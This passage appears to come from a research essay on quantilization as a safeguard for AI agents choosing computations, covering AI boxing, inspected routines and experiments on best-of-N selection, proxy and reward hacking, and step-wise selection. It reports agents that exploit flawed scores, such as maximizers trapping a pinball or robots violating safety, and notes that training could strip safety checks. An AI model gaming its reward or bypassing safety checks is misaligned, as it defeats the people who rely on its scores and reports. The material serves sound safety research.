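*planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* applies this idea to a superintelligent AI. The argument is that isolation may be one of the few approaches that can be proven safe, whereas proving that an AI has safe objectives would be extremely hard. A commenter replies that such a proof isn't worth much if it holds only because the AI can't communicate with the outside world. This objection is weaker for a quantilizer's candidates, since the agent may need only a score from most of them, but it still applies to the selected computation, whose full result the agent has to read.

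Neither kind of isolation protects simulated minds. As one step in its argument, *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* claims that a mind running under homomorphic encryption could be conscious. If so, encryption would hide the mind's suffering from everyone outside without reducing it.

### Running only inspected routines

A library of inspected routines, considered earlier as a base distribution, would make it much safer to rank candidates by running them. If people can establish that each of 200 routines does harm at most once in a billion runs, the agent could run all 200 and rank them exactly, with a total risk of harm of at most one in five million.

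The agent could then use only methods that someone had inspected. The routines would probably also have to be simple enough for people to inspect properly. Small routines may also be less likely to contain daemons. *Open question* traces daemons in Solomonoff induction to "too much compute", and a routine that can run for only a few steps has little room to simulate an agent. But the paper leaves open whether even the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a daemon.

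Inspection also relies on a routine doing only what it appears to do. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists systems that can unexpectedly run arbitrary programs, including systems that seem unrelated to computing. Attackers can use this ability against the rest of a system. For example, a routine meant only to display documents might run a program hidden in one. Inspectors therefore have to consider every input a routine might receive, as well as its code.

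Designers can also combine these methods. Suppose an agent draws 10,000 proposals, ranks them by prediction, picks ten at random from the best 100 and runs those ten in isolation. If one base computation in 100,000 does harm, each of the ten has at most a one in 1,000 chance of doing harm, so the chance that any of them does is at most one in 100. Isolation that prevents 99% of the harm lowers this to one in 10,000, although it would not lower the risk of suffering inside a simulation. If the agent then acts on the best of the ten results, that action can be up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base process, because the first selection can multiply its probability by up to 100 and the second by up to 10.

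## The third dispute: what experiments on selecting outputs and reasoning show

The cost bound holds however bad the scores are, but only experiments can show how often real scores are wrong and how much an agent gains from selection. No published experiment appears to have quantilized an agent's choice of computations. The closest ones select among recorded behavior, finished answers, robot movements or steps of reasoning. Their results differ on how much selection is too much and on whether selecting at every step does worse than selecting once at the end.

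### Carey's test of quantilizers

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy score that differs from true performance. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. True performance is that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spends there.

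People had recorded 901, 3,835 and 380 attempts at the three tasks. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate those recordings. Carey reports results for q of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and compares the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with an agent trained to maximize the proxy.

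The maximizing agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than these agents in every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

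The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, so the result there is disappointing. One likely reason is the small number of recordings, since the top 1% is about four games, compared with 38 attempts in Hopper. Lowering q raised the proxy score in the other two tasks but had no clear effect in pinball, which suggests that the networks didn't learn to imitate the selected games. The guarantee covers a draw from the selected recordings, but a network trained to imitate them can do much worse. An agent that draws computations, ranks them and runs one of the best would avoid this problem because it has no imitation step after the selection.

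### When more selection lowers true quality

Language models provide more data because researchers can draw thousands of answers to one question. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) generated about 20,000 answers per question and used reward models, which are trained to score answers, to pick among them. The table shows how picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers (best-of-N with N = 8,192) changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small model far weaker than current ones.

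| Reward model | Elementary math (GSM8K) | Math and chemistry (MMLU) | Advanced math (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Very strong selection left the model performing worse only with the weakest reward model, and the drop on MMLU is about as large as its margin of error. On GSM8K with that reward model, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

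The cost bound helps explain the fall. A score's squared error is never negative, so it can be treated as the cost. Best-of-N has a cost factor of at most N, so if the average squared error is ε² under the base distribution, it is at most Nε² for the selected answer. The typical error therefore grows no faster than the square root of N. If scores run from 0 to 1 and are typically off by 0.02, the limit is 0.2 for N = 100 and 1, the whole scale, for N = 2,500. Huang and colleagues prove that losses can grow at about this rate. Their analysis also implies that the best N rises slowly as scores improve. Reducing the typical error by a factor of eight raises the best N only about fourfold.

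Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-N and several related methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. So once that average has risen and started to fall, stronger selection won't raise it again.

They illustrate this with 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy score is accurate except at the top, where higher scores mean lower true quality. Even when only the top 5% of answers had misleading scores, best-of-N did worse than a softer rule once N reached about 50. The softer rule draws N answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely, and its true reward was about 10% higher. The highest-scoring of 10 answers falls in the misleading top 5% about 40% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 does so 92% of the time.

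A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would do even worse here, because it would always pick a misleading answer. With q = 0.5, it would do so only 10% of the time. Quantilization protects well against errors that are rare under the base distribution, but an error that affects one answer in 20 is not rare.

Khalaf and colleagues also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, sometimes adding noise to a quarter of the labels. Some of these models produced the same rise and fall. When a reward model disagreed with the larger one throughout, not selecting at all worked best. Adjusting the softness of the selection avoided the fall, but finding the right setting requires true scores for a sample of answers, which designers won't have for a harm they haven't thought of.

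### More draws without stronger selection

In best-of-N, raising N both uses more computation and selects more strongly. Huang and colleagues separate these effects with a method that gives no weight to answers scoring below a cutoff and increasing weight to answers scoring further above it. A separate setting limits how much more likely any answer can become. If scores run from 0 to 1 and this setting is 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 10. This limit makes the method resemble a quantilizer, except that weight rises gradually above the cutoff. Drawing more answers brings the agent closer to the resulting distribution without making that distribution more extreme.

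With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, this method raised accuracy by 0.9%, whereas best-of-N lowered it by 5.6%. With the largest reward model, it raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% from best-of-N. These figures use the best setting for each case, and many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. The method in *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also aims at a fixed distribution that favors high-scoring answers, and its average error over five benchmarks fell steadily with more computation.

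This supports fixing q in advance for computations too. If computing becomes cheaper, an agent with a fixed q can draw and rank more proposals while keeping the same fraction of them. A best-of-N agent that used the savings to raise N would select more strongly, even if nobody had decided that it should.

### Selecting at every step

Robots that replan as they move choose many times in one task. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, a robot's controller proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a simulator predicted their results, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted result for five time steps before choosing again. A task could involve 40 such choices. The researchers added errors to the simulator, such as noise in the positions of objects.

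Over all 60 test cases, raising N from 1 to 75 still helped slightly. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and the share with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, violations fell to 4.5%, so the simulator's errors removed most of the safety benefit.

Performance did get worse on some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks involving simulated people, with a simulator that exaggerated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out these groups after seeing the results, which makes them weaker evidence. But they found a similar fall, from 77% to 64%, when they used 18 repetitions per task instead of ten.

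Part of the problem was unsafe movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, which filtering by the same simulator can't remove. To isolate them, the researchers took one set of recorded decisions with noisy object positions and discarded every movement predicted to be unsafe. Unsafe movements still got through in 95 decisions when the robot had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. With the exaggerated arm response and N = 75, softer selection reduced violations over all cases from 9.5% to 7.2% and raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%.

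In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared step-by-step selection with drawing complete solutions. Their search kept several partial solutions, extended each in eight ways, and used a scoring model to choose which to continue. With a single solution, search was well ahead, by more than 20 percentage points on one elementary-math test. On the MATH benchmark, drawing complete solutions overtook one version of the search at four solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32. On the hardest level of problems, which the models had not trained on, the same version went from 1.2 points ahead to 32.8 points behind.

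Most of the failures came from selection. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, at least one correct partial solution was available at some step, and the scoring model discarded all the correct ones. Choosing partial solutions at random, favoring those with high scores, raised the chance that a correct one survived a given selection by about 2 to 12 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues' results show that repeated selection can eliminate every good line of reasoning early, after which more computation is of little use. They don't show that an agent should select only at the end, because Yu and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the solutions is correct, whereas an agent usually has to commit to one. Picking that one from 32 complete solutions would need a scoring model too, and that model could also make mistakes.

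*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. One language model proposed four or eight actions at each turn of a task in a computer terminal, and a second, generally stronger model chose one to carry out. On 89 tasks, this raised the success rate of the agent using Qwen3.6-35B from 47.5% to 52.8% with four proposals and 55.2% with eight. An agent using the larger K2-Horizon improved from 73.3% to 77.9% with four, but only to 76.7% with eight. With eight proposals, both agents took about half as many turns but used five to nine times as many output tokens in total.

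By the product rule, choosing among eight proposals at each of 34 turns could multiply expected harm by up to 8^34, or about 10^30, yet the agents improved. The rule describes the worst case, while these tests measured ordinary success. With 356 attempts in each condition, they could not have detected a harmful action whose probability had risen a thousandfold from one in a billion.

Selection also changed which precautions the agents took. The second model favored actions that edited or tested something over those that only read files, so testing became more common and inspection became rarer. Bhandari and colleagues also used a language model to check attempts at 36 of the harder tasks for bad behavior. With eight proposals, the share of attempts with risky actions rose from 3% to about 4% for K2-Horizon and fell from 10% to about 3% for Qwen3.6. Neither change was statistically significant.

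They did not compare this method directly with selecting whole attempts, but they give a practical reason for choosing at each turn. The agent carries out only the action it selects. Choosing among eight complete attempts would require eight copies of the environment, and an agent working on someone's own computer has only one.

### Changing whole traces or single words

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison between one choice and many, and uses no reward model. It takes the probability that a language model gives to a complete reasoning trace, raises it to the fourth power and rescales, so likely traces become much more likely. The usual alternative, low-temperature sampling, applies the same power separately to each token (a word or part of a word).

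A small example with the second power shows the difference. Suppose reasoning that starts with step *a* can continue in only one way, giving a trace with probability 0.4. Reasoning that starts with *b* can continue in three ways, each giving a trace with probability 0.2. Squaring the probabilities of whole traces gives 0.16 for *a* and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for *b*, so the agent starts with *a* 57% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the first step alone gives 0.16 for *a* and 0.36 for *b*, so the agent starts with *a* only 31% of the time. The step-by-step method favors *b* because its three traces are together more likely than the one from *a*, even though each is less likely.

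Sampling exactly from the distribution over whole traces would take far too much computation, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a trace and deciding at random whether to keep each change. On the MATH500 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% without any adjustment, 69.0% with low-temperature sampling and 74.8% with the whole-trace method. The whole-trace method beat low-temperature sampling in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models and four tests, but it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

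The advantage doesn't appear in every experiment. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and slightly below the 11.1% from always taking the likeliest token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a method that targets the same distribution, runs 7 to 40 times faster, and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons, so computing needs are a smaller obstacle than they were.

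These experiments give some support to choosing once over whole traces, but only for accuracy. The score is the model's own confidence, and nobody measured harm. Using the same power for traces and tokens doesn't give the two methods the same cost factor, so we can't tell from the results which performs better at a given level of risk.

### Models trained to reason less

Developers can also train a model to choose its computations well. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a reward based on the value of computation. The reward increases with how much a line of reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and decreases slightly with the length of the reasoning. For each question, the researchers drew four lines of reasoning, kept the highest-scoring one that reached the right answer, and trained the model on the results. They repeated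 this process for several rounds.

With three small models, the method produced 36% to 37% fewer tokens than prompting them to reason step by step, and 20% to 27% fewer than a similar training method that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. The models also wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones. Kassenaar and colleagues continue this line of work with a more recent model that chooses how much to reason.

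Such training optimizes the choice of computations, but not mildly. Keeping the best of four traces multiplies a trace's probability by at most four, but each round draws from the model that the previous round produced. Five rounds could therefore multiply that probability by up to 4^5, or 1,024, even if each model learned its examples perfectly. The reward also depends only on the answer and the length, so training could remove safety checks, just as selection by the usual value of computation can. The experiments did not test whether it does.

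### A direct test

The simplest direct test would record the results of many computations once and then calculate what different selection rules would have done with them. Suppose a language model must repair a faulty program on an isolated machine. For each of 200 tasks, it independently draws ten first computations, such as reading the error log or rewriting a function, and runs them. Starting from each result, it draws and runs ten follow-up computations, and a fixed rule turns each outcome into a repair. This gives 100 traces per task and 20,000 in all, from 22,000 computations.

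The base distribution weights all of a task's traces equally. A separate model scores each step and each finished trace by how much it seems to help the repair. The researchers record whether each repair works and whether the trace changed any files outside the project, which does not affect the scores. They can then compare the following rules without running anything again.

| Rule | Traces it can choose | Largest cost factor |
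|---|---|---|
| Base process | All 100 | 1 |
| One choice over whole traces | Best 10 | 10 |
| Two quantilized steps | Best 32% at each step | About 10 |
| Quantilizing only the second step | Best of ten after a random first step | 10 |
| Maximizer | Best one | 100 |

The bound on harm is a theorem, so the experiment would measure how close harm comes to it when real models supply the scores, and which of the three rules with a factor of about 10 repairs the most programs. Suppose exactly one trace in each task changes files it shouldn't, a base rate of 1%. A quantilizer over whole traces keeps 2,000 of the 20,000. If the scores are unrelated to harm, about 20 of those will be harmful, and the rate stays at 1%. If the harmful traces get the highest scores, all 200 of them will be kept, and the rate rises to 10%. The maximizer's rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

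Researchers could also have the scoring model predict the value of each first computation before it runs, and check how much worse the selection becomes. They could use longer traces to test whether the gap between choosing once and choosing at every step grows as the theory predicts. They still could not measure very rare harms, since 20,000 traces would probably contain no example of a one-in-a-million harm. The common harm in this experiment could stand in for rare ones only if scoring models overrate both to a similar degree.
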